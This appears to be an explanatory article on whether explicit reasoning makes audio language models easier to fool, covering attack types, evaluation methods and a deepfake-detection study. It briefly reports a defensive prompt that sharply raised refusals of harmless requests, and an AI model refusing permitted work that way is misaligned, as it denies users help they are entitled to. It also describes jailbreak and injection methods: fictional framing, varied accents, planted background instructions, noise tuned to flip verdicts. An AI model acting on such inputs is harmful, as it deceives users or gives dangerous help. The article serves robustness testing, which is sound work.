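# Does explicit reasoning make audio language models more vulnerable to adversarial inputs?

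## Audio language models, explicit reasoning and adversarial inputs

An audio language model is a language model that receives sound through an audio encoder and answers in text or speech. People use these models to transcribe meetings, answer questions about a recording, name the emotion in a voice, or judge whether a voice is genuine or a deepfake (synthetic speech that passes for a real person's). Many can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called explicit reasoning or chain-of-thought. The written steps are called the reasoning trace. Explicit reasoning has made text models better at mathematics and programming, and developers have applied it to audio models too.

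An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered or composed to make a model give a wrong or harmful answer. Traffic noise laid over a cloned voice can be one, and so can a background instruction to ignore the user. Developers can often run the same model, or two closely matched ones, in a reasoning mode that writes out its steps or a direct mode that answers at once, so they have to decide which mode is harder to fool.

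### From sound to text

Early systems chained a speech recogniser to a language model, which received only the transcript. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that this design passed recognition errors on to the language model and lost non-verbal cues, such as the sarcasm in a spoken "great". Newer systems give the language model features of the sound itself. The survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual design as an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model.

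The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how the system converts a recording into vectors (lists of numbers). It resamples the recording to 16,000 samples a second and computes a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column of the chart covers 25 milliseconds, and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds. Convolution layers then shorten this sequence sixteenfold, and attention layers turn the result into one vector for about every 160 milliseconds of sound, or roughly sixty vectors for ten seconds of speech.

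The adapter translates those vectors into the space that the language model uses for text. It can be very small. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026), which cuts recordings into 30-second chunks, uses a two-layer network. The language model then treats the sound vectors as part of its prompt and writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the division of labour as deliberately uneven, with the encoder supplying a stable summary of the sound and the language model handling meaning, context and instructions. Some designs differ, such as the model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025), which first converts sound into discrete audio tokens that it can both read and generate.

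Each of these stages can lose detail. A 160-millisecond frame is about as long as a short syllable, so a click or a clumsy splice is encoded in the same vector as the sounds around it. The encoder's training also affects which details are kept. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) states that, for an earlier model, speech recognition made up 90% of the encoder's training data. That favours details that help to identify words, and breath sounds or room echo seldom do.

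A model may miss something audible even when its encoder has captured it. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Sound Go?*, attached five different encoders to the same language model of 4 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a model's internal vectors, and compared the probes with the model's own multiple-choice answers. With the best encoder, probes on the encoder's vectors averaged 83.3% accuracy over fifteen tasks, while the model's answers averaged 38.1%. On a test of musical notes, the probes scored 97% and the model 14%. Most of the information was still recoverable at the last layer of the language model. Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters, at most about 26,000 numbers per task, raised the model's accuracy by 30 to 42 points on average.

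A probe shows only that the information is present, and this was a small model built for the experiment. But if larger models behave the same way, a detector could have good evidence of a fake in its internal vectors and still answer "real". Written reasoning might help the detector use that evidence, or it might add another step where the evidence is lost.

### Four ways to make a model reason

The simplest way to make a model reason explicitly is to add "think step by step" to the question, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In the tests of *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), this clearly improved several audio models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio, but another model, R1-AQA, often returned an answer without the requested reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies the opposite failure, in which language models keep reasoning after an instruction to stop. It compares remedies that range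 from switching the thinking interface off to writing the opening words of the answer for the model. Testers who rely on prompts therefore have to read the outputs to know whether the model reasoned.

Developers can instead fine-tune a model on written traces. Each training example contains a recording, a chain of reasoning and an answer, and the model learns to produce the reasoning and answer from the recording. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks*, trained detectors on AI-written traces that comment on six features of a voice: prosody (tone and pitch), hesitations, speed, speaking style, signs of life such as breathing, and recording quality. A verdict of real or fake follows each trace.

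The *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2025) argues that most audio models learned to reason from traces derived from text models, and so reason about a transcript or caption rather than the sound itself. Such a model attributes a song's melancholy to "lyrics mentioning sadness" when its minor key is better evidence. This habit would be a serious handicap in deepfake detection, because a cloned voice can speak ordinary words.

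In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. For audio questions, the StepFun-Audio Team gave 0.8 of the reward for a correct answer and 0.2 for including any reasoning. Without the reasoning reward, traces shrank from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 during training, because a short answer earned just as much as a long one. Accuracy on MMAU, a test of audio understanding, was 76.5% without the reasoning reward and 77.7% with it. Neither part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning described the recording. The team filtered for that separately when it selected traces for further fine-tuning.

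Finally, some models, such as the one in *MiMo-Audio*, let users turn thinking on or off. Qwen3-Omni instead comes as separate Instruct and Thinking models, so a difference between them may reflect their training as well as the reasoning itself. Commercial models often run in thinking mode by default, as all 16 proprietary configurations did in *Can Omni-modal LLMs Understand Spoken Intentions?* (2026), so tests of these models on default settings are tests with reasoning on.

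Developers combine these methods. Step-Audio-R1, for example, was trained with both fine-tuning on traces and reinforcement learning. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a method that organises acoustic information in hidden vectors before the response begins. This falls outside explicit reasoning because it produces no text for an auditor to read.

### Kinds of adversarial input

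Adversarial inputs differ in what they change and in what the attacker hopes to get.

| Input | What changes | What the attacker wants | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic attack, random or ordinary | The sound signal, through noise, echo, stretching or volume | A wrong verdict or transcript | A cloned voice phones a bank with rain in the background, and the detector labels it real |
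| Acoustic attack, optimised | The sound signal, through a disturbance computed against a model | A wrong output, sometimes one the attacker chose | A podcast carries a faint hiss that listeners ignore and that garbles a model's transcript |
| Linguistic attack | The words of a transcript, which a speech synthesiser then speaks | A fake voice that passes as real | A scammer rewords a cloned relative's plea for money, and the new version gets past the detector |
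| Misleading speech or text | The other things the model receives along with the task | An answer that serves the attacker and not the user | A voice behind a recorded job interview tells the model to rate the candidate highly |
| Harmful spoken request | The wording or delivery of a request | Help that the model should refuse | Someone wraps a dangerous question to a voice assistant in a bedtime story |

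The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the result the attacker intended, though studies differ in which inputs they count.

Nguyen and Le's ordinary acoustic attacks include background noise, stretching, fades and echo. These require no knowledge of the model, and a bad phone line could produce several of them. In an optimised attack, by contrast, the attacker tunes the disturbance to the target model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Peri and colleagues in which such attacks succeeded 90% of the time with full access to the model's internals and 10% without it. A model that withstands random noise may therefore still fail against a tuned signal.

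Linguistic attacks are unusual because they change the text given to a speech synthesiser without editing the waveform. In an example from Nguyen and Le, "She spoke clearly" becomes "She spoke flawlessly". The meaning barely changes and the voice stays the same, but the synthesiser produces different sounds and a different rhythm. The detector therefore receives different audio, with no added noise or echo that would reveal the change.

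Hou and colleagues tested five models with misleading speech. They inserted spoken instructions that competed with the user's question, biased remarks that could sway the answer, and false reference points for a model judging emotion or sound quality. They also played sounds such as running water over a user's question, which is an acoustic attack if attacks are classified by what they change. Misleading text works in much the same way. For example, a typed question may assert that the speaker is angry.

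In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) use "acoustic" only for changes in how a person speaks, such as accent or emotion, and call changes to the waveform "signal" attacks. They put 100 harmful requests to each of ten open models. When the requests were spoken plainly, the models gave unsafe responses 7.1% of the time. Fictional framing raised the figure to 37.6%. Trying each request in several accents, emotions and other styles of delivery raised it to 45.8%, although this figure counts an attack as successful if any one version of the request works.

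### Two opposing expectations

One expectation is that explicit reasoning protects models against adversarial inputs. In direct mode, a deepfake detector produces a verdict from the sound vectors alone. In reasoning mode, it may first write that the speaker takes no breath between long sentences, then use that observation along with the audio to produce the verdict. Noise that would change a direct answer may leave some of these observations intact, or the model may describe the noise itself as an anomaly in its reasoning.

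Results on unattacked audio give this some support, at least for tasks with several steps. In *Probing Large Audio-Language Models for Compositional Understanding of Sounding Actions* (2026), the thinking versions of audio models gained about 3 percentage points on direct recognition and about 12 on a two-step task. On one set of spoken questions in the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, the Thinking model scored 83.0 and the Instruct model 68.1.

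Explicit reasoning could also make a model more vulnerable, because a mistaken step feeds into the next one just as a correct step does. The model may make the mistake itself. *MiMo-Audio* reports that thinking helped with speech but hurt with sound effects and music, and that the failed cases pointed to hallucinations in the thinking. In the Qwen3-Omni pair, the Thinking model did worse than the Instruct model both on clean read speech (2.22 errors per hundred words against 1.22) and at naming musical genres (89.0% accuracy against 93.0%). An attacker may also introduce the mistake, for instance by planting a spoken claim that the model adopts as a premise in its reasoning. Nguyen and Le draw a comparison with verbal overshadowing, the finding in psychology that describing a face or voice in words can impair later recognition of it.

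Both expectations assume that the reasoning trace influences the answer and is not just a justification added afterwards. In an experiment in *Beyond Accuracy*, harmless variations of the prompt changed answers no more than usual, but false perceptions and swapped answers in the reasoning did change the output of models in reasoning mode. *Beyond Accuracy* takes this as a sign that the written steps influence the answer. If so, the trace can make an answer wrong as well as correct it.

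Whether explicit reasoning helps or hurts may depend on what the attack targets. Noise damages the evidence before the model starts reasoning, and no amount of reasoning can restore information missing from the sound vectors. A planted instruction, by contrast, can be perfectly audible, and the model may use its reasoning either to recognize that the instruction comes from an intruding voice or to work out how best to follow it. When a harmful request is wrapped in a story, the model might reason its way to a refusal or to an excuse for complying. Resistance to one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the others.

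Hou and colleagues found that GPT-4o-audio was almost unaffected by biased remarks but among the models most vulnerable to spoken instructions. Across their five models, those with higher scores on a general reasoning test tended to be slightly more robust to interfering sounds and biased remarks, but less robust to spoken instructions and false reference points. Five models are weak evidence for a correlation, and the test measures reasoning ability, not the effect of turning reasoning on. Nguyen and Le tested that effect directly by comparing five models with and without reasoning mode. Acoustic attacks succeeded more often with reasoning mode in all five models, while linguistic attacks succeeded more often in two and less often in three.

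## How to test whether reasoning changes vulnerability

When testers compare a model with and without reasoning, the result depends on how they choose the two versions, which errors they count and how they build the attack. A careless choice in any of these can make the more vulnerable version look safer.

### The pair to compare

The cleanest comparison uses one model that can run with thinking on or off, as in *MiMo-Audio*, because both modes then share the same weights, including the encoder. The modes can still differ, since the developer may have trained them on different examples or recommend a different temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) for each. A tester can run both at the same temperature, but the difference in training would remain. The result therefore applies only to that model's two modes, which is enough for someone deciding whether to turn thinking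 on.

Prompting works with almost any model, but a prompt that elicits reasoning often changes something else too. For example, "Examine the recording step by step for signs of synthesis" elicits written steps, but it can also make the detector more likely to label any clip fake. The detector then misses fewer fakes, and the tester may credit the reasoning rather than the wording of the prompt.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, measured a shift of this kind in text models. They gave each model conflicting estimates of a quantity from four sources, one of which backed its estimate with statistics that were either valid or mathematically impossible. They scored the model's own estimate from 0, if it followed the other sources, to 1, if it followed this one. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check the statistics for consistency lowered the score by 0.15 when they were impossible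 and by 0.17 when they were valid. A checklist naming the exact flaws lowered it by 0.45 for impossible statistics and 0.30 for valid ones. The prompts mostly made the model more sceptical of the statistics, whether or not they were valid.

A tester who relies on prompts should therefore keep the task description identical and change only the last instruction, for example from "write your steps, then the verdict" to "write only the verdict". It is harder to confirm that the model complied when the service hides the reasoning, as GPT-5.4's did in Pradhan and Goley's experiments.

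Fine-tuned pairs are harder to interpret, because training on reasoning traces changes the model's weights as well as the form of its answer. Nguyen and Le computed the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, on both the reasoning and the verdict. If the verdict is one word at the end of two hundred, training mostly teaches the detector to imitate the prose. The detector may end up worse at telling real from fake, and it might be just as bad if it gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning.

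The necessary control is a second copy of the same base model, trained on the same recordings and labels for the same number of steps, but without the reasoning traces. Matching the number of steps matters because the amount of training can otherwise vary between models, as it did when Nguyen and Le trained each model until it converged.

Another run can separate the effect of training on reasoning traces from the effect of writing out reasoning steps. The tester makes the trained model answer immediately, for instance by supplying the opening words of the verdict. If the model is still as easy to fool, the training is the more likely cause. If it becomes harder to fool, the written steps were probably making it more vulnerable. The test is imperfect because the model was not trained to answer in this format.

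Comparing different models gives the weakest evidence about reasoning because it cannot isolate the effect of reasoning from other differences. Sibling releases such as the two Qwen3-Omni models differ at least in training, and unrelated models may also differ in size, encoder and safety training. Such a comparison can still help a buyer choose a product.

### What to count

Suppose a tester runs *N* clips through a detector, clean and then attacked. Let *C* be the number it gets right when clean, and *L* the number of those that it gets wrong under attack. Let *G* be the number it gets wrong when clean but right under attack, which can happen by luck. Finally, let *S* be the number of attacked clips on which the attacker gets the desired result. Three measures are in common use:

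$$\text{success over all inputs} = \frac{S}{N}$$

$$\text{success over inputs right when clean} = \frac{L}{C}$$

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{C - L + G}{N}$$

Feng and colleagues use the formula over all inputs for harmful requests. This counts requests that would have worked without any attack, so the success rate for plain requests has to be reported too. For a detector, this measure equals 100% minus accuracy under attack if any wrong verdict counts as a success. The formula over only the inputs the detector classified correctly without an attack excludes errors that the attack did not cause, but it also excludes evidence that the detector was already poor.

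An invented example with 1,000 clips shows the consequences. It assumes that no clip goes from wrong to right under attack.

| | Direct mode | Reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 990 | 700 |
| Lost under attack | 300 | 175 |
| Success over clips right when clean | 30.3% | 25.0% |
| Success over all clips | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| Accuracy under attack | 69.0% | 52.5% |

The attack flips 25% of the verdicts that reasoning mode gets right on clean audio, compared with 30.3% for direct mode, so reasoning mode looks safer by this measure. But reasoning mode is wrong on nearly half of all attacked clips, and direct mode on fewer than a third. Reasoning mode has fewer flips partly because it already misjudged 300 clips without an attack. The 700 it judged correctly may also have been the easy ones. The tester can compare flips on the clips that both modes judge correctly when clean to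 find out whether reasoning makes a correct verdict easier to flip. The tester should also report accuracy under attack on all clips, because users face all of them.

A success rate can be impossible to interpret if its denominator isn't stated. In one row of Nguyen and Le's results, a direct-mode detector has a clean accuracy of 0 and an attack success rate of 100%. Unless the 0 is rounded, the detector got no clean clips right, so *L*/*C* is zero divided by zero and the 100% must come from another formula.

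Detectors that fail in opposite ways can also have the same overall accuracy. On a set of 500 real and 500 fake clips, a detector that labels everything "fake" and one that labels everything "real" both score 50%. At a bank, the first would block every customer and the second would admit every scammer. If the tester attacks only fake clips, the all-fake detector looks perfectly robust because its attack success rate is zero.

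Overall accuracy can hide poor performance on real clips when most of the test set is fake. In Nguyen and Le's clean tests, one reasoning-mode detector was 96.1% accurate. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 97.9% for fake clips but only 78.4% for real ones. The scores in their table imply that roughly nine in ten clips were fake, so a detector that called everything fake would have been about 90% accurate. A tester therefore needs to measure the share of real clips labelled real and the share of fake clips labelled fake, both with and without an attack.

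The same problem arises outside deepfake detection. When Pradhan and Goley asked six text models to review statistical claims one at a time, the models criticised every claim, including the valid ones. Criticising every flawed claim therefore didn't show that a model could tell flawed claims from valid ones, so Pradhan and Goley counted how often it named the specific flaw. For harmful requests, the equivalent check is how often the model refuses harmless ones. Feng and colleagues found that a defensive prompt cut average attack success from 24.5% to 6.4%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.1% to 46.1%. If reasoning mode produced the same pattern, it would look like a large improvement to anyone who measured only attack success.

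The number of tries also matters. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, and tries are independent, at least one of *K* tries succeeds with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on a text model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% attack had 392 responses per request to choose from, and the 31% attack had one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

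This can distort a comparison between modes even when both get the same number of tries. Suppose direct mode always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and always refuses the other 80, while reasoning mode has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try. With one try per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With twenty tries, direct mode stays at 20% and reasoning mode reaches about 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they raised the temperature in Llama 2 chat models. Success on a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while success within 49 tries climbed. A tester should report both the single-try and the many-try rate, since the many-try rate matters to an attacker who can keep calling back.

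### Building the attack for each mode

Some attacks, such as rain at a set loudness, are fixed before the test. For these, the tester should save each attacked clip and run the same file through both modes. In Nguyen and Le's acoustic attacks, the noise level, the amount of stretching and the strength of the echo are chosen at random, so generating a new clip for each mode could give one mode louder rain than the other.

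Optimised attacks need a separate version for each mode. In direct mode, the verdict is the first word of the output. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute how a tiny change to each audio sample alters the probability that this word will be "real", adjust the samples accordingly, and repeat. In reasoning mode, the output starts with the reasoning trace, and the verdict may come two hundred words later. Noise optimised for the first word may have little effect on that verdict. If the tester reuses it, the attack success rate in reasoning mode may be low only because the attack targeted the wrong word.

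Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish attacks built on the system under test from "transfer" attacks, which are built on a different system. Two modes of the same model can differ enough that an attack built on one is effectively a transfer attack on the other. The optimised attacks of Peri and colleagues rarely succeeded without access to the model's internals, so a poorly matched attack can make almost any system look robust.

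An attack on reasoning mode could instead raise the average probability of a wrong verdict across many sampled traces. It could also aim for an opening sentence that leads to the wrong verdict, such as "The speaker breathes naturally". Both methods take more computation, because the model has to write out all or part of a trace at each step. The tester should set the same limit on the loudness of the disturbance in both modes and keep optimising in each until the success rate stops rising, because an equal number of steps could end the attack on reasoning mode too early.

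The tester should then try each finished attack on both modes and compare the highest success rate in each mode. Suppose a hiss tuned to direct mode succeeds 80% of the time in that mode and 20% in reasoning mode, while a hiss tuned to reasoning mode succeeds there 75% of the time. Testing only the first hiss would make reasoning appear to cut the risk by 60 percentage points, but the true benefit is closer to 5 points.

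This also applies to attacks that don't alter the waveform. Nguyen and Le's linguistic attack uses TextFooler, a program that searches for synonyms that preserve a sentence's meaning but lower a classifier's accuracy. The synonyms it finds depend on the classifier guiding the search, so a tester has to run the search separately against each mode.

Feng and colleagues recommend testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are redesigned around their target, although their own experiments did not include adaptive attacks with access to a model's internals. A tester who can run only fixed attacks should claim robustness only against attacks of that kind.

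### Separating a difference from chance

With the same clips in both modes, the tester can use McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend it for comparing two versions of a language model. Let *b* be the number of clips that flip only with reasoning, and *c* the number that flip only without it. The statistic is

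$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

Suppose a model answers correctly on the same 1,000 clean clips with and without reasoning. Under attack, it gets 120 of them wrong only with reasoning and 80 wrong only without it. McNemar's statistic is (120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8.0. If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 1 in 200 tests (p ≈ 0.005).

The other 800 clips flip in both modes or in neither, so they cannot show which mode is more fragile. If the modes were equally fragile, each of the 200 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and the test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 120 to 80. Kübler and colleagues calculate this probability exactly from the binomial distribution, which is safer when disagreements are few. Their test is one-sided because they wanted to detect only deterioration. Reasoning could help or hurt,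 so a two-sided test is appropriate here. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts before squaring it. In this example, the correction lowers the statistic to 7.6 and barely changes the p-value.

A test that ignores the pairing could miss the effect. If 300 of the 800 other clips flip in both modes, the success rates are 42% and 38%. A test that treats these rates as coming from two separate sets of clips gives a p-value of about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant.

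The difference here is 40 clips in 1,000, or 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 6.8 points. The p-value does not measure the size of this effect. With only 100 clips and the same rate of disagreement, the difference would have to reach almost 9 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. A small test that finds no significant difference is therefore poor evidence that reasoning is harmless.

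McNemar's test also assumes that the clips are independent. Twenty clips of the same cloned voice are not independent, because a model's vulnerability to that voice affects them all, so it is safer to group clips by speaker in the analysis. Nguyen and Le instead applied Welch's t-tests to success rates from different attacks. These tests treat each rate as one observation, regardless of how many clips it summarises, so they cannot replace a clip-by-clip comparison.

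Results can also vary by chance because the model may answer the same clip differently on a second run. A clip that a detector labels correctly nine times in ten has a 10% chance of "flipping" with no attack. When Kübler and colleagues reran a text model of 8 billion parameters with an identical command, 1.3% of its answers changed between right and wrong, even at temperature zero. They cite Yuan and colleagues, who found that supposedly harmless technical changes moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. A tester should therefore run the clean clips twice in each mode and report how many flip. If reasoning mode is less stable, some of its apparent vulnerability to attack will be ordinary variation.

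Repeated runs also make a test more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing reduces this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

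Repeated runs can be combined by majority vote or by averaging. *DRBENCHER* (2026) takes a majority vote over three runs per question, then applies McNemar's test. This suits a system that will also vote in deployment. Otherwise the vote can hide risk, because a clip that fools the detector in one run out of three counts as safe. Averaging keeps this information: the tester calculates how often each clip flips in each mode, then takes the difference for each clip. A permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues use for scores other than right and wrong, randomly swaps the two modes' results within each clip thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one.

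### Length, missing answers and judges

Reasoning mode introduces errors of its own because it produces more text, and a trace that hits the token limit may stop before the verdict. Noisy audio may lengthen the trace, so a limit that is high enough for clean clips can be too low for attacked ones. The tester should record the length of every output and repeat the test with a higher limit. To test whether long reasoning is harmful, the tester should run the same clips under several limits. Sorting traces by length will not show this, because difficult clips may cause both longer traces and more errors.

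Other outputs contain a verdict that the scoring program cannot find. Kübler and colleagues dropped a mathematics test for one model because a parsing mismatch had pushed even the unmodified model's score close to zero. Reasoning traces create more opportunities for such failures, since a trace may mention both "real" and "fake" before the final verdict.

Counting every unreadable answer as a successful attack penalises the mode that writes more. Dropping those answers breaks the pairs and may remove the hardest clips. It is better to report them as a separate category and calculate the success rate both ways. If 40 of 1,000 answers are unreadable, the two rates can differ by 4 points, as much as the whole effect in the McNemar example. Whether an unreadable answer helps the attacker also depends on the system. A bank might send a call without a verdict to a human, in which case the attack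 would not have succeeded.

For harmful requests, another language model usually judges whether each response is unsafe, and the judge can make different errors in each mode. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result. If the true success rate is α, the judge catches a share TPR of the truly unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, then

$$\text{measured success} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

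In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The formula gives those numbers if the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. Reasoning could plausibly cause a similar difference in the judge's errors, because a model may describe a dangerous request in its trace before refusing it, and a judge that reads the trace may mistake the description for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues also note that measured attack success has been found to fall as responses get longer, possibly because the judge's errors change with length.

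The remedy is to have people label a sample of responses from each mode, and to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each. Rearranging the formula then gives a corrected rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{measured success} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This correction recovers 50% for both systems in the example. It is unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is close to zero.

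If some of the test requests are harmless, the results can be misleading even when compliance is judged perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found some that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model reasons that such a question is harmless and answers it, the test counts its good judgement as a safety failure.

### What a report must state

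- **The pair:** the weights, training data, prompts, temperature and token limit for each mode, and how often reasoning mode actually produced reasoning.
- **The counts:** the number of clips in each class, and how many each mode got right when clean and under attack. For harmful requests, the refusal rate on harmless ones.
- **The success rate:** its formula, its denominator and the number of tries per input.
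- **The attack:** which mode the tester built it against, its limits on loudness and computation, and its success on the other mode.
- **The comparison:** the two counts of disagreements, the size of the difference with its confidence interval, the number of runs per clip and the flip rate between clean runs.
- **The scoring:** the number of unreadable answers and the judge's error rates, separately for each mode, and whether the judge read the trace.

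## Deepfake detection: attack success with and without reasoning

In January 2026, Nguyen and Le published the most direct test so far of whether reasoning makes an audio model easier to fool. *SARA* (Nguyen, Fleming and Le, 2026), a later revision with Charles Fleming of Cisco, added a fifth model, a second set of training traces and tests on three more datasets. Reasoning made the detectors worse on average under acoustic attacks. Under linguistic attacks, reasoning helped some models and hurt others, and much of the apparent benefit came from detectors that were already failing without an attack.

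### Design

The study trained its detectors on the "logical access" part of ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection of real and fake English speech. The fakes in this part come from speech synthesis and voice conversion (software that makes one person's speech sound like another's). According to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), human listeners could not tell some of these fakes from real speech.

The five open models were Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, Google's Gemma 3n, IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 and Nvidia's Audio Flamingo 3. The researchers fine-tuned them with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing and freezing a model's original weights and training only small added matrices.

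Direct mode must also have involved training, since most of the direct detectors scored above 97% on clean audio. But *SARA* doesn't state whether the two modes shared any weights or received the same number of training steps. The results therefore can't separate the effect of writing out reasons from the effect of learning to write them.

Nguyen and Le used GPT-5 to write several thousand training traces and fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on them. (In the revision, they attribute the initial traces to Gemini 3.1 Pro and add 100 examples annotated by the researchers.) Qwen2-Audio then rewrote the traces for the whole training set, producing three versions for each clip, and a majority vote selected the most consistent one. Accuracy stopped improving after three rounds. All the models were trained on these rewritten traces. The final set held 25,108 clips, 90% of them fake, and the traces for fake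 clips averaged 345 tokens.

The three acoustic attacks follow Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CLAD*, who tested how simple edits affect conventional detectors:

- **Background noise:** white noise, or recorded sounds such as rain, footsteps and coughing.
- **Time and pitch:** speeding the clip up or slowing it down by 5% or 10%, or shifting it by up to two seconds so that the end wraps round to the beginning. Despite the name, the stretching leaves the pitch alone.
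- **Shape and space:** changing the volume, fading the clip in or out, or adding an echo.

For the linguistic attacks, the researchers used Kokoro, an open speech synthesiser, with four voices: American and British, male and female.

### Accuracy before any attack

On clean ASVspoof clips, reasoning helped one model, made almost no difference to another and hurt three. The table gives overall accuracy and the F1 score for real speech.

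| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Real-speech F1, direct | Real-speech F1, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 92.1% | 97.0% | 72.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 98.0% | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.7% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 97.8% | 96.4% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 99.9% | 96.1% | 99.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3n | 99.9% | 95.6% | 99.5% | 82.0% |

*SARA* reports an average loss of 3.15 points (p = 0.069), but that average includes only the three models that got worse. Across all five models, average accuracy falls from 97.5% to 96.7%. For comparison, AASIST-2, a specialised detector that writes no text, scored 99.6%.

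These small losses in accuracy understate the errors on real speech because the test has so few real clips. Granite's scores imply that in reasoning mode it recognised about two thirds of the real clips and called the rest fake.

### Acoustic attacks

Averaged over the three attacks, every model had a higher attack success rate in reasoning mode.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
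| Qwen2-Audio | 36.6% | 45.7% | +9.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 40.7% | 46.1% | +5.4 |
| Gemma 3n | 30.6% | 49.1% | +18.5 |
| Granite Speech 3.3 | 34.4% | 49.7% | +15.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | about 26% | about 46% | about +21 |
| **Average** | **33.6%** | **47.4%** | **+13.8** |

Attack success rates rose with reasoning in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and attack. The exceptions were Granite under the shape-and-space attack, where the rate stayed at 50.0%, and Phi-4 under the time-and-pitch attack, where it fell by one point. The figures for Audio Flamingo 3 were calculated from the overall averages. Among the other four models, the largest rise was Granite's under background noise, from 12.1% to 48.6%.

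The reported p-value of 0.0003 assumes that the 15 combinations are independent, but three attacks on the same model are not. Averaging the results for each model leaves five observations and a p-value of about 0.009. Five models are a small sample, but a rise in all five is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is harder to tell what kind of failure the numbers describe because *SARA* defines attack success rate only as "vulnerability to manipulation" and gives no denominator. It also doesn't report how many attacked clips were real, or how often the attacks fooled the detectors on real clips and on fake ones.

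The clips used for the acoustic results were probably half real and half fake, though this is not certain. The clean accuracies listed beside those results differ from those in the main test. Granite's reasoning mode, for instance, drops from 96.1% to 82.1%. A detector that recognises two thirds of real clips and nearly all fakes would score about 84% on an even mix. The same calculation comes within about three points of the listed figure for both modes of Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4, and for Granite's direct mode. It fails for Gemma's reasoning mode, which should score about 96% but is listed at 77.3%.

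Giving every clip the same label produces a 50% error rate on an even mix of real and fake clips. Reasoning-mode rates were close to this for the four models with a published breakdown by attack, with ten of the twelve between 44% and 52%. Direct-mode rates for the same models range from 12% to 50%. Some of the reasoning detectors may have stopped distinguishing real from fake and labeled every noisy clip fake, a possibility the published figures can't rule out.

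Qwen2-Audio's errors under acoustic attack count against the most extreme form of this. When Nguyen and Le assembled a sample of the model's outputs under these attacks, they found at least 25 fakes that it had called real and at least 25 real clips that it had called fake. The model therefore made errors in both directions, at least across all the attacks together.

Wu and colleagues edited only fake clips and counted a success only when a detector accepted one as real, so that they measured only one kind of error. White noise raised the share of fakes accepted by Res-TSSDNet from 1.6% to 51.3%, but lowered it from 0.8% to 0.1% for AASIST, which seems to have treated noise as a sign of a fake. Stretching the clips made all of the detectors accept fewer fakes, probably because it leaves artefacts that resemble those of synthetic speech.

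If detectors tend to classify stretched speech as fake, many of the "successful" time-and-pitch attacks in the reasoning study could be real clips that the detector labeled fake, which wouldn't help a scammer.

### How much of the rise comes from the attack

How to interpret the rise in attack success also depends on the rate's unreported denominator. If the rate covers only clips that a detector classified correctly before the attack, reasoning made correct verdicts easier to overturn. If it covers all clips, part of the rise may just reflect reasoning mode's higher error rate on clean audio.

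The next table assumes the second definition. For the four models whose clean accuracy in this test is known, it subtracts the clean error rate from the average error rate under attack.

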